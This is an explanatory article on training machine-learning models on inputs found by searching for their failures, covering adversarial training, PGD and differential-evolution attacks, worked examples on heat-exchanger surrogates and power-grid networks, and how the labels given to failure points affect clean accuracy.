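# Training on a model's discovered failure points, and what it costs in accuracy

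## How training on failure points works

Training on failure points means searching for inputs that a machine-learning model gets wrong, making new training examples at or near those inputs, and training the model again. Researchers have tried it on image classifiers, neural networks that stand in for slow physics simulators, and language models. It has different names in different fields, including adversarial training, hard-negative mining and counterexample-guided augmentation. The retrained model often makes fewer errors on the kind of input that the search found, but it may do worse on ordinary inputs that it handled well before.

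### The loop

A failure point is an input, found by deliberate search, on which the current model is wrong or very uncertain. The best-known example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can record, then gave the photograph to an image classifier, GoogLeNet. Nobody would notice the change, but it turned the classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. Training on failure points takes five steps.

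1. Train a classifier on labelled photographs in the usual way.
2. Search for inputs on which it fails. Here that means starting from the panda photograph and looking for a small change to the pixels that changes the answer.
3. Label what the search finds. The altered picture still shows a panda, so the label is "panda".
4. Add the picture and its label to the training data. New examples of this sort are targeted data.
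5. Retrain, and go back to step 2. The retrained classifier has different weights and therefore different failure points, so last round's altered panda may now get the right answer while a new one does not.

The oracle is whatever supplies the label in step 3. It can be a person, a simulator, a renderer or a second model acting as judge. In the panda example, it is just a rule to copy the original photograph's label, which is safe as long as the change is too small to alter what the picture shows.

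Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, ran the loop on a car detector with a renderer as the oracle. Their program composes road scenes from 35 backgrounds and 36 car models, using 14 numbers to set the background, the number and positions of the cars, the brightness, the contrast and so on. Because the program places the cars, it can label their positions exactly without extra work. A scene counts as a failure if the detector's precision (the share of its detections that are right) or recall (the share of the cars that it finds) drops below 0.75. Failures are added to the training set, and a log of what they have in common is used to direct the next round of search towards, for example, white cars on forest roads.

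Clean accuracy and robust accuracy measure how this training affects a model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right after a stated attack has altered them. Robust accuracy means little without its threat model, the set of changes that the attack may make. A common threat model for images lets every pixel value change by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale. For models that output a quantity instead of a class, such as surrogates (neural networks trained to imitate a slow simulator), the equivalent measurements are clean error and robust error.

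### Picking inputs and making inputs

The search in step 2 can use existing inputs or generate new ones. Research on active learning, in which the current model is used to choose which inputs the oracle labels next, made this distinction early. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes three settings. In the pool setting, the algorithm ranks a large set of unlabelled inputs and sends the most informative ones to the oracle. In the stream setting, inputs arrive one at a time, and the algorithm immediately requests a label for each input or discards it. In query synthesis, the algorithm creates a new input and requests its label.

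Carefully choosing which points to label can save a lot of labelling. In a toy example, Settles drew 400 points from two overlapping clouds and trained a simple classifier to tell the clouds apart. With 30 randomly chosen labels, it reached an accuracy of 0.7. With 30 labels at the points where the classifier was least certain, it reached 0.9, because those points lie close to the boundary between the clouds.

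Unlike synthesised points, points from a pool or a stream come from the real distribution of inputs, so the oracle can usually make sense of them. Settles describes how Baum and Lang had a network compose images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images contained no recognisable symbol, only hybrids of several. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, had foreseen a similar difficulty with medical images, since a system must produce a convincing X-ray of a tumour with particular features before anyone can diagnose it.

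Synthesis does much better when the oracle is not a person. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that designed experiments on yeast, mixed the growth medium and recorded whether a given mutant thrived. Any mixture the robot can prepare has a definite outcome, so no query is meaningless. Its materials cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment next, and a hundredth as much as running random experiments.

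The altered panda is a synthesised query too. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that adversarial training resembles active learning, with the human labeller replaced by a rule that copies labels from nearby points. They also note that, unlike the shifted or rotated images often used to enlarge a dataset, the new inputs are unlikely to occur naturally. This matters for clean accuracy because synthesis can fill the training set with inputs that no ordinary test contains, whereas a pool yields only the kinds of input the model will meet in use, though a selection rule may change their proportions. However, synthesis can also find failures that no pool contains.

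Training on the real inputs a model is most uncertain about does not protect it against altered ones. In *Robust Active Learning*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers with standard active learning, then attacked them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks used as the standard test. Robust accuracy stayed below 0.20% in every case, even where clean accuracy approached 100%. When they trained on an attacked version of each selected image instead, robust accuracy ranged from 2.35% to 63.85%. The existing rules for selecting informative images all led to lower robust accuracy than random selection, although several led to higher clean accuracy. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the unbalanced sets those rules select. Their own rule, which kept the selected set representative of the whole, did slightly better than random selection.

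### The min-max objective

Adversarial training is the form of the loop with the clearest mathematics. It trains on worst-case altered inputs and recomputes them against the current model as training goes on. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,W_\theta(x,y)\,\big], \qquad \text{where} \quad W_\theta(x,y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

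Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $(x,y)$ for an input and its correct label, drawn from the distribution of ordinary data. The loss $L$ grows as the prediction gets worse. The set $\mathcal{S}$ is the threat model, and $\delta$ is one change from that set. The inner maximum, $W_\theta(x,y)$, is the largest loss that any such change to a given input, such as a panda photograph, can cause with the current weights. The expectation averages this worst loss over the data, and the outer minimum means that training seeks weights that make the average small. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

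If the worst loss for some photograph is close to zero, then no permitted change can make the classifier get that photograph wrong. But this holds only for the true maximum, and the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks as the input varies, so a search may stop at one that is not the highest. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here. It repeats the step

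$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps in training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with a step size $\alpha$ of 2 and a limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The attack begins at a random point within the limit, so a pixel value of 120 in the original photograph might start at 117. Backpropagation, the same procedure that computes the updates in training, gives the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which shows for every pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient. If the sign is positive, the value goes up by 2, to 119. The projection $\Pi$ keeps the value between 112 and 128, so 119 is allowed. If the sign stays positive, the next four steps raise the value to 127. The sixth would raise it to 129, but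 the projection brings it back to 128, where it stays. All 3,072 values in the image move at once, each according to its own sign.

Small changes can do this much damage because their effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues worked this out for a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. In an image, the shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel is too small to see.

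How close PGD comes to the true maximum has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based searches would find little more, though Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated points with higher loss could exist. A short search still misses some failures. One of their networks was 56.1% accurate against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, all under the same limit of 8. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and a better attack may lower it.

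The outer minimisation is simpler. At each update, the training program replaces the photographs in the batch with their PGD versions and takes an ordinary training step on them. Danskin's theorem shows that this lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments. All five steps of the loop now fit inside a single update, so the classifier never trains for long on out-of-date failures.

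### Earlier versions of the loop

Angluin formalized the idea in 1988 using two kinds of query that a learning algorithm can send to an oracle. A membership query presents one item and requests its label. An equivalence query presents a complete hypothesis, and the oracle either confirms it or returns a counterexample. Suppose the task is to learn which of two poker hands wins, and the hypothesis is that the first hand wins whenever it holds two or three cards of equal value. The oracle could return a pair of twos as the first hand and a pair of jacks as the second, since the first hand holds a pair but loses.

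Angluin doubted that a human expert could answer equivalence queries correctly and proposed drawing random examples instead, treating any that the hypothesis gets wrong as the counterexample. A hypothesis that makes no errors over enough draws is probably seldom wrong on inputs drawn in the same way. But random draws would almost never produce the altered panda, so a classifier can pass this test and still fail on pictures of that kind. The loop therefore needs a deliberate search.

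Object detection researchers arrived at the same loop because a detector that slides a window across an image may face 100,000 patches of background for every real object, far too many to train on. Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection*, observed that further training on wrongly classified patterns easily corrects a detector's errors. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, trace the standard procedure, hard-negative mining, back to Sung and Poggio. In this procedure, researchers train a detector on all the objects and a small random set of background patches, run it, add its false alarms to the background set, and train again. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, valued the procedure because it spared them from choosing non-faces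 by hand to represent everything that is not a face.

Shrivastava and colleagues performed both steps of this alternation within a single update. Their network computes the loss on about 2,000 candidate regions in each image, discards near-duplicates, and learns only from the 64 remaining regions with the highest loss. On a standard benchmark, PASCAL VOC 2007, this raised one network's detection score by 2.4 points over the usual sampling rule. Training on failures improved performance on ordinary images in this case, but every region came from a real photograph, so the targeted data and the test data were of the same kind.

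The strictest version of this method comes from program synthesis. In *Sketching with Partial Programs* (2006), by Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, a programmer writes a program with holes and a specification of what it should compute. One solver fills the holes so that the program is correct on a small set of inputs. A second solver looks for an input on which the completed program violates the specification, and adds it to the set. Solar-Lezama calls this cycle counterexample-guided inductive synthesis in *Program sketching* (2012). It stops when no counterexample exists or no way of filling the holes works. The cycle must eventually end because a program with $m$ input bits has at most $2^m$ counterexamples, and every later version of the program must be correct on each one already found.

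Sanjit Seshia co-wrote both the 2006 paper and the car-detector study by Dreossi and colleagues, which applied the counterexample loop to neural networks. The loop guarantees less in this setting. Retraining lowers a network's average loss without ensuring that it gets any particular example right, so the network can improve on new failure points while forgetting, which means getting worse on data it handled well before. The search also normally stops when the budget runs out, without proof that no failures remain.

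The two papers that established adversarial training report different effects on clean accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the computation required by using the fast gradient sign method, which amounts to one PGD step of the full permitted size. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, giving clean and altered digits equal weight. Clean error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. Error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though only against the same one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples alone. Their clean accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.8% on MNIST and from 95.2% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10, where the trained network reached 45.8% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD. The experiments differ in task, in attack and in whether clean examples stayed in the training data, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. They leave open when training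 on failures lowers clean accuracy, and whether developers can control the loss.

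## How failure points are found

A search for failure points needs a score for how badly the model does on an input and a way to choose the next input. Some methods need the model's weights, while others need only its answers. Methods also differ in what they score, which limits the failures they can find. Most of the searches below score errors or large shifts in the output, but chemists often score uncertainty instead. Some tests choose inputs by sampling a renderer's settings, and language models can write test prompts for other language models.

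### Gradient ascent

PGD, the repeated uphill step used in adversarial training, needs gradients, which usually means access to the weights. With them, a few dozen steps can be enough to find a failure point, even for an image. Each step takes longer than a prediction because it also requires backpropagation. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives times of 2 milliseconds for a prediction and about 50 for a gradient step, for surrogates with 15,908 outputs.

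The gradient describes the loss only near the current input, so PGD can settle on a peak that is not the highest or stall where the loss is nearly flat. It is also poorly suited to discrete choices, such as which three of a hundred sensors to alter.

### Differential evolution

Differential evolution needs only the model's outputs. It keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones from the differences between them. Roy and colleagues used it to look for sensor readings that would distort a surrogate's output. When they allowed one changed reading, each candidate consisted of the position of the input to replace and its new value. They rescaled the inputs to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and kept new values between −1 and 1. They scored each candidate by the percentage change it caused in the surrogate's output.

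Here is a population of four, with invented scores.

| Candidate | Input to replace | New value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.4 | 6% |
| B | 97 | −0.5 | 14% |
| C | 61 | −0.9 | 9% |
| D | 55 | −0.3 | 5% |

1. **Population.** Scatter the candidates over the permitted range and score each one. B is the best so far.
2. **Mutation.** To challenge A, start from B and add a fraction of the difference between two other candidates. C minus D is (6, −0.6). Half of that is (3, −0.3), so the mutant is (100, −0.8). Round the position to a whole number, and move any value outside the limits back to the nearest limit.
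3. **Crossover.** Build a trial candidate by taking each number from either the mutant or A, at random. One possible mixture is (20, −0.8). Roy and colleagues set the probability of using the mutant's number to 1, so their trial was always the mutant itself.
4. **Selection.** Run the surrogate on the trial. If it scores 19%, it takes A's place. If it scores 4%, A stays.

A generation ends once the search has compared every candidate with a challenger. The steps come from differences between candidates, so they are long while the population is scattered and shorten as it gathers around a peak. The method doesn't need a usable gradient, and it can handle whole-number choices such as an input's position.

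However, it needs many more runs of the model. Roy and colleagues used 40 candidates for one changed input, which allows up to 6,000 runs over the maximum of 150 generations, and 400 candidates for ten changed inputs, which allows up to 60,000. An attack took from 30 seconds to 5 minutes on a data-centre GPU. The method also gives no proof that the best candidate is the worst failure.

### The heat-exchanger experiment

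The surrogates in this experiment predict pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points in a heat exchanger. They have 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat flux at 100 positions along the wall. Roy and colleagues trained four architectures on 1,236 simulations and attacked each on 310 test samples, altering up to 1, 3, 5 or 10 inputs. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the predicted fields by more than 30%.

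| Architecture | Clean error | Success, 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 1.34% | 9.4% | 13.1% | 22.6% | 36.1% | 38.3% |
| NOMAD | 1.28% | 8.6% | 22.6% | 47.7% | 62.3% | 47.7% |
| S-DeepONet | 1.45% | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 62.8% |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.52% | 24.5% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 37.0% |

The four architectures have almost the same clean error, so ordinary testing would not reveal that S-DeepONet is much easier to attack. The largest shifts, from 37% to 63%, are 25 to 42 times the clean error. In their abstract, Roy and colleagues attribute this range to changes in fewer than 1% of the inputs, but their tables give it as the maximum over all attacks, including those that changed ten inputs. With 102 inputs, fewer than 1% means one input, and no single-input attack moved the output by more than 40%. Shifts above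 40% required changing at least three inputs for S-DeepONet and five for NOMAD. Changing one input was still enough to move the output by more than 10% on every test sample for three of the architectures, and on 87% of samples for NOMAD.

Random changes within the same limits rarely worked. Roy and colleagues tried 50 on each sample, and success rates ranged from 0% to 8.7%. When three inputs were changed, random changes succeeded on 1.0% of samples for S-DeepONet, while differential evolution succeeded on 94.5%. The comparison is not quite even because differential evolution could try thousands of candidates per sample.

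PGD did much worse than differential evolution on two of the architectures. On POD-DeepONet, PGD succeeded in 0% to 6% of cases, while differential evolution succeeded in 34% regardless of how many inputs could change. On S-DeepONet with three changed inputs, PGD succeeded in 6% of cases and differential evolution in 94%. (The rates for differential evolution here differ slightly from those in the table above.) Roy and colleagues attribute the POD-DeepONet result to nearly flat gradients. Their settings may also have contributed, because they gave PGD 100 steps of size 0.01, which could move a value across at most half of the permitted range.

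On NOMAD, by contrast, PGD had the higher success rate with one, three and ten changed inputs, reaching 82% against 66% with ten, so differential evolution must have missed some failures. Repeating differential evolution would probably not have revealed this, because its success rates hardly varied over five random seeds. PGD was also quicker, at 4 to 5 seconds per attack on every architecture except S-DeepONet, where it took about 52. On MIMONet, differential evolution did better with fewer than ten changed inputs, and the two methods tied at 36% with ten.

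Roy and colleagues measured error by comparing each attacked prediction with the surrogate's own prediction for the unaltered input, not with a new simulation. Faster fluid at the inlet changes the real pressure, so some of the change in the prediction may be correct. One of their theorems implies that as a surrogate becomes more accurate, its response to a change in input approaches that of the real system, so even a perfect surrogate could fail this test if the physics were sensitive enough. The experiment finds inputs to which the surrogates respond strongly, but only new simulations could show how wrong those responses are.

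### Effective perturbation dimension

To explain why some architectures give way after a few changes, Roy and colleagues measured how sensitive each one is to each input. Let $s_i$ be the size of the combined response of all the outputs to a small change in input $i$. The effective perturbation dimension is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

$d_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of inputs that matter. If the output responds to only one input, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 1. If it responds equally to all 102, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 102. If it responds to two inputs with sensitivities of 3 and 1, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 16/10, or 1.6, which is less than 2 because the second input matters less than the first.

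POD-DeepONet had a value of 1.0, S-DeepONet 4.4, NOMAD 31.3 and MIMONet 31.9. A low value means that attacking a few inputs can do most of the damage that attacking all of them could. The amount of damage also depends on how large the sensitivities are. POD-DeepONet's sensitivity is the most concentrated, but its average sensitivity is less than half that of S-DeepONet and about an eighth that of NOMAD and MIMONet. It also builds each predicted field from 32 fixed patterns, which Roy and colleagues argue limits how far its output can move. The success rate of attacks on it therefore hardly rises when they may change more inputs. S-DeepONet has no such limit, and its sensitivity is concentrated enough that changing three inputs can do great damage.

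The sensitive inputs also differ between models. S-DeepONet reads the 100 heat-flux values one after another with a recurrent network and passes on only the network's final state, so the last few values have the most influence. Successful attacks on its heat-flux inputs clustered at those positions, and the correlation between an input's sensitivity and how often it was targeted was 0.99. Differential evolution found these positions without using gradients. MIMONet and NOMAD take in the whole heat-flux profile at once, and their sensitivity spreads over about a third of the inputs. POD-DeepONet responds almost entirely to the inlet readings rather than the heat flux, even though its input layers have the same design as NOMAD's.

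The training data probably allowed these differences. In every simulation the heat flux follows a sine curve along the wall, and only the height of the curve varies. A network could compute that height from almost any of the 100 values, so the data doesn't determine which ones it should use.

Because of the sine curve, some of the attacks may also be unrealistic. Roy and colleagues describe the altered readings as physically plausible because each stays within one standard deviation of the mean. But they use a single mean for all 100 positions, which makes the lowest permitted replacement 6,285 watts per square metre. At the ends of the wall, where S-DeepONet is weakest, the curve falls almost to zero. A replacement there is an ordinary heat flux overall, but the training data had no such value at that position.

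### Proving the worst case

For a small network, exact optimisation can find the worst failure and prove that no other is worse. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *Enriching Neural Network Training Dataset to Improve Worst-Case Performance Guarantees*, did this for surrogates that predict the cheapest generator settings for a power grid from the demand at each of its nodes, or buses. Their networks had three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and each neuron output $\max(0, \hat z)$, where $\hat z$ is its input. Such a neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output $\hat z$. They gave each neuron a variable $y$ that must be 0 or 1, together with the constraints

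$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \bar z\, y, \qquad z \le \hat z - \underline z\,(1-y)$$

where $z$ is the neuron's output, and $\underline z$ and $\bar z$ are lower and upper limits on its input. If $y$ is 0, the first and third constraints force $z$ to 0. If $y$ is 1, the second and fourth force it to equal $\hat z$.

Once every $y$ has a value, the network is linear and the worst input is easy to compute. Sixty neurons allow $2^{60}$ on-off combinations, about a billion billion, but a mixed-integer solver can discard large groups of them by proving that none allows a larger violation than the largest found so far. The solver returns the demand pattern that makes the network break a generator limit by the largest amount. A second optimisation measures how far from that point violations nearly as large still occur, which gives a box from which to draw new training inputs.

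A neural network with a low average error can still have a very large proven worst case. One network with an average error of 1.2% had a worst violation of 1,280 MVA on a 57-bus grid whose maximum load is 1,375 MVA. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, proved worst cases up to ten times as large as those found by conventional methods. These worst cases lay at the edges of the range of training inputs, and random sampling seldom sets many demands to their limits at once.

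Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis then trained on new inputs from these boxes. Across four grids, the worst violations were 31% to 76% lower than when they added random points to a fixed dataset instead. Average error on ordinary test inputs also fell slightly on every grid, for instance from 1.2% to 1.1% on the 57-bus grid.

Exact search requires access to every weight, and the computation it requires can grow very quickly with the number of neurons. It also finds only failures that its constraints describe. The program of Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis includes the generator limits but not the correct settings, so it cannot detect predictions that are badly wrong but within the limits.

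Larger networks need a proof method that takes less computation. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, handled grids of up to 793 buses with bound propagation, which encloses each neuron's response between two straight lines and carries the resulting limits through the network. This gives a ceiling that no violation can exceed, though possibly no input comes near it. For one network on the largest grid, the worst violation of a generator's active-power limit among 5,000 test samples was 0.75, in multiples of a reference power, while the ceiling was 3,820. Giraud and colleagues attribute the high ceilings largely to loose bounds and a time limit on the calculation. Adding a penalty on the ceiling to the training loss lowered the ceiling to 4.66, but the worst sampled violation was almost unchanged at 0.76. The penalty made the network easier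 to verify, but these figures do not show how much safer it became.

If the true function is available, a search can look for the largest true error directly. Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, runs a global optimiser called DIRECT on the difference between the function and the network, adds the worst point to the training data, and retrains. DIRECT samples the permitted input range ever more densely. If neither the function nor the network can change faster than some fixed rate, the largest error it has found will eventually be within any chosen tolerance of the true maximum. This can take a very long time when there are many inputs. A grid with ten values per input has 100 points for two inputs but $10^{102}$ for the 102 inputs of the heat exchanger, so the guarantee is most useful for functions with few inputs.

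### Steering an image generator

The methods so far search for each failure separately. Another option is to train a generator that produces failures on demand. *Crucial-Diff* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this for detectors of defects in industrial parts and of polyps in colon images. Its generator is a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. It takes a picture of an undamaged part and paints a defect inside a chosen box.

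During training, the detector gives every pixel in each generated image a probability of belonging to a defect. The feedback loss is the squared difference between the average probability inside the box and the average outside it, plus a regularisation term. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.1, the squared difference is 0.64. If the generator makes the scratch fainter and the average inside falls to 0.2, the squared difference drops to 0.01. Training therefore pushes the generator towards defects that the detector cannot tell from the background.

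The easiest way to hide a defect is to leave it out, and Yao and colleagues found that steering alone did produce images with no defect. They therefore combined steering with a second component trained only to draw realistic defects, and trained new detectors on the generated images. On the industrial parts, average precision, a measure of how well the detector picks out defective pixels, was 77.8% with the realistic component alone, 78.6% with steering alone and 83.6% with both.

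Training the generator this way requires gradients from the detector. Training took 61 hours for all object types together, compared with 172 for an earlier diffusion method, and each image then needs only 30 denoising steps. The method cannot find failures that the generator cannot produce, and it does not search for false alarms on sound parts because the loss rewards only hidden defects.

### Whether failure points carry over to another model

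Each of these searches targets one particular model, and the failure points it finds may not cause failures in another. Roy and colleagues tested this by applying single-input attacks designed for one architecture to the other three. Attacks designed for S-DeepONet changed its output by more than 30% in 83% of cases, but changed the other architectures' outputs that much in only 2% to 6% of cases. Part of this gap arises because the other architectures are harder to attack. Even attacks designed for them succeeded on only 9% to 25% of samples.

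The other three do not show the same pattern. Attacks designed for MIMONet passed the 30% mark in 12.5% of cases on MIMONet itself and in 25% of cases on S-DeepONet and POD-DeepONet. The samples seem very small, since 12.5% could be one attack in eight. Every successful single-input attack on MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet changed the inlet speed or temperature, so these three models share their most vulnerable inputs.

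Failure points depend on the model being searched. Yao and colleagues found that the same detector gave very different scores to two nearly identical pictures of a broken bottle, and they acknowledge that images tailored to one detector's weaknesses are less useful for others. Exact search also depends on the model, because the model's weights are part of the problem given to the solver. Training changes those weights, so Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis repeated their search every 200 iterations during training.

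A targeted dataset made for one model may therefore be a poor choice for another. When attacks changed three inputs, about half of the successful ones on S-DeepONet altered only the heat flux, which hardly affects POD-DeepONet's output. Training POD-DeepONet on those inputs would probably do little to correct its failures, which come from the inlet readings.

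## What label a failure point receives

A failure point needs a label before it can be added to the training set. Standard adversarial training keeps the label of the original input, which teaches the model not to react to the change that produced the failure point. Other methods query an oracle for the true output at the new input, which teaches the model the correct reaction. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) calls the first goal local invariance and the second local equivariance. The two goals are the same if the change doesn't alter the true output. If it does, the original label is wrong for the new input, and training on it can also raise the error on ordinary inputs.

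### A worked example

Suppose the true function is $x^2$ and the model is $f(x) = ax^2$, with one adjustable number $a$. Training on the ordinary input 1.0, whose label is 1.00, gives $a = 1$, which is right everywhere. Now a search moves the input to 1.1. The model correctly predicts 1.21 there, but the kept label is still 1.00, so the prediction counts as an error of 0.21. Fitting both points by least squares gives

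$$a = \frac{1.00 + 1.21 \times 1.00}{1^2 + 1.21^2} = \frac{2.21}{2.4641} \approx 0.897$$

| Label at 1.1 | Fitted $a$ | Prediction at 1.0 | Prediction at 1.1 | Prediction at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, 1.00 | 0.897 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 3.59 |
| Recomputed, 1.21 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 4.00 |

Keeping the label flattens the curve and raises clean error from zero to about 10% at every input, including the original input of 1.0. Recomputing it leaves the curve unchanged, because the new label already agrees with the curve.

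Full adversarial training does less damage here because its search can also move the input down to 0.9. The true value there is 0.81, so keeping the label at 1.00 pulls the curve back up. The worst error is smallest when the upward and downward pulls balance, at $a = 0.990$, which leaves a clean error of 1%. More data would not remove this error, because the best value of $a$ for any ordinary input $x$ above 0.1 is $x^2/(x^2 + 0.01)$, which is always below 1.

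Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that this can happen with any model. For some functions and some kinds of noise, adversarial training with kept labels has at least a 50% chance of leaving an error above a fixed amount, however large the dataset. Replacing the kept label with an estimate of the true output at the moved input, such as the average label of the nearest training points, can fix this. If the estimate is good enough, the largest error at any input shrinks to zero as the data grows. In simulations with three functions, kept labels sometimes did as well as estimated ones and sometimes did worse, so the size of the bias depends on the function.

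### When the kept label is safe

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) shows that, given unlimited data, ordinary and adversarial training lead to the same best model if the true output stays the same under every change to the input that the threat model allows. The altered panda meets this condition, as do most photographs after such tiny changes.

The condition cannot hold for every possible image. A long enough series of tiny changes can turn an image of a panda into one of a gibbon, so the true label must change at some step. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out more generally that if labels were constant around every input in a connected space, the whole space would have one label. Keeping the original label is therefore safe only for images that lie further from a true class boundary than the attack can move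 them.

Regression usually has no such margin. A molecule's energy changes whenever its atoms move, so Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, argue that adversarial examples are not well defined for regression models. They search for atomic positions on which several networks disagree, then calculate new energy and force labels for those positions. Keeping the original label does little harm only when the change to the input barely affects the true output.

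The same choice arises when scoring a surrogate. The heat-exchanger experiment used no new simulations, but *Robust DNN Surrogate Models with Uncertainty Quantification via Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a test in which a simulator computed the true output at every altered input. Under a one-step attack, the mean squared error of an ordinarily trained surrogate rose to more than five times its clean value. The worst attack on an adversarially trained surrogate raised its error by less than 18%.

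Small changes to an image can make its original label slightly wrong. An altered picture may still look most like a panda but be more ambiguous than before. If a tenth of such pictures deserve another label but all of them keep "panda", a tenth of the labels are wrong. Dong, Liu and Shang argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) that this noise explains why robust accuracy often starts to fall late in adversarial training. They replaced the original label with a mixture of 80% softened probabilities from a network that had already had adversarial training and 20% the original label.

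This raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.67% to 84.26% and robust accuracy from 47.35% to 49.05%, measured at the best checkpoint from each run. Both also rose on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, but clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 47.72% to 47.46%. The gains may not come only from more accurate labels, because soft labels can help training in other ways. A mixture with settings fixed in advance already raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 48.76%, though it raised clean accuracy only to 82.89%.

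Pang and colleagues used a toy problem in which they knew the true class probabilities. When they kept the original labels on the moved inputs, the model learned a curve that was too smooth, even with 60,000 examples. When they used the true probabilities at the moved inputs instead, the model came close to the right curve. Real datasets do not include these probabilities, so for real images they had to change the loss function.

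### Changes that alter the true class

A classifier can also fail by giving the same answer when the right answer has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such failures in MNIST digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each digit, their program found the most similar training image of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the digit to resemble it more, within a fixed limit. Forty people then labelled the altered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

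The automatic method succeeded on 21% of digits when it could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and on 37% when the limit was 0.4. Another version could change pixels by any amount but changed only about 26 on average, and it succeeded on 55%. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, and 88% of the edits at the 0.4 limit succeeded.

Networks trained to resist small changes did worse on these images than an undefended network. When a change of up to 0.3 switched people's answer, the undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at that same limit never did. Another network was proven to keep the correct original label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On digits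 altered by hand, it matched people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it concerns the original labels, which are no longer correct for many of these images.

A smaller limit reduces the problem, but even networks trained with limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these changes than the undefended network. Training on rotated and shifted digits as well brought the networks closer to human judgement, though those trained with large limits still did worse than the undefended one. Tramèr and colleagues also show why a simple measure of distance is unlikely to solve this. A measure that always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes could be used to classify every image correctly, so it is as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

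MNIST is an extreme case because researchers can train networks on it to resist very large changes. The usual limit of 8/255 for colour photographs is much smaller, although Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

### Comparing oracles

| Oracle | Cost of a label | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the original label | Almost nothing | Changes that alter the true output |
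| Simulator | One full simulation | Approximations built into the simulator |
| Renderer | One rendered image | Scenes that differ from real photographs |
| People | Paid time, often from several people | Ambiguous inputs |
| Panel of judge models | A few model runs | Mistakes that the judges share |

Simulators can take so much computation that they limit how many failure points a project can use. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) describes an aluminium dataset that needed 6,300 quantum-mechanical calculations, each on more than 100 atoms, to cover eight crystal structures. Choosing the calculations by active learning often cuts the number needed tenfold. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues save further calculations by merging nearly identical geometries and discarding those for which their networks already make similar predictions.

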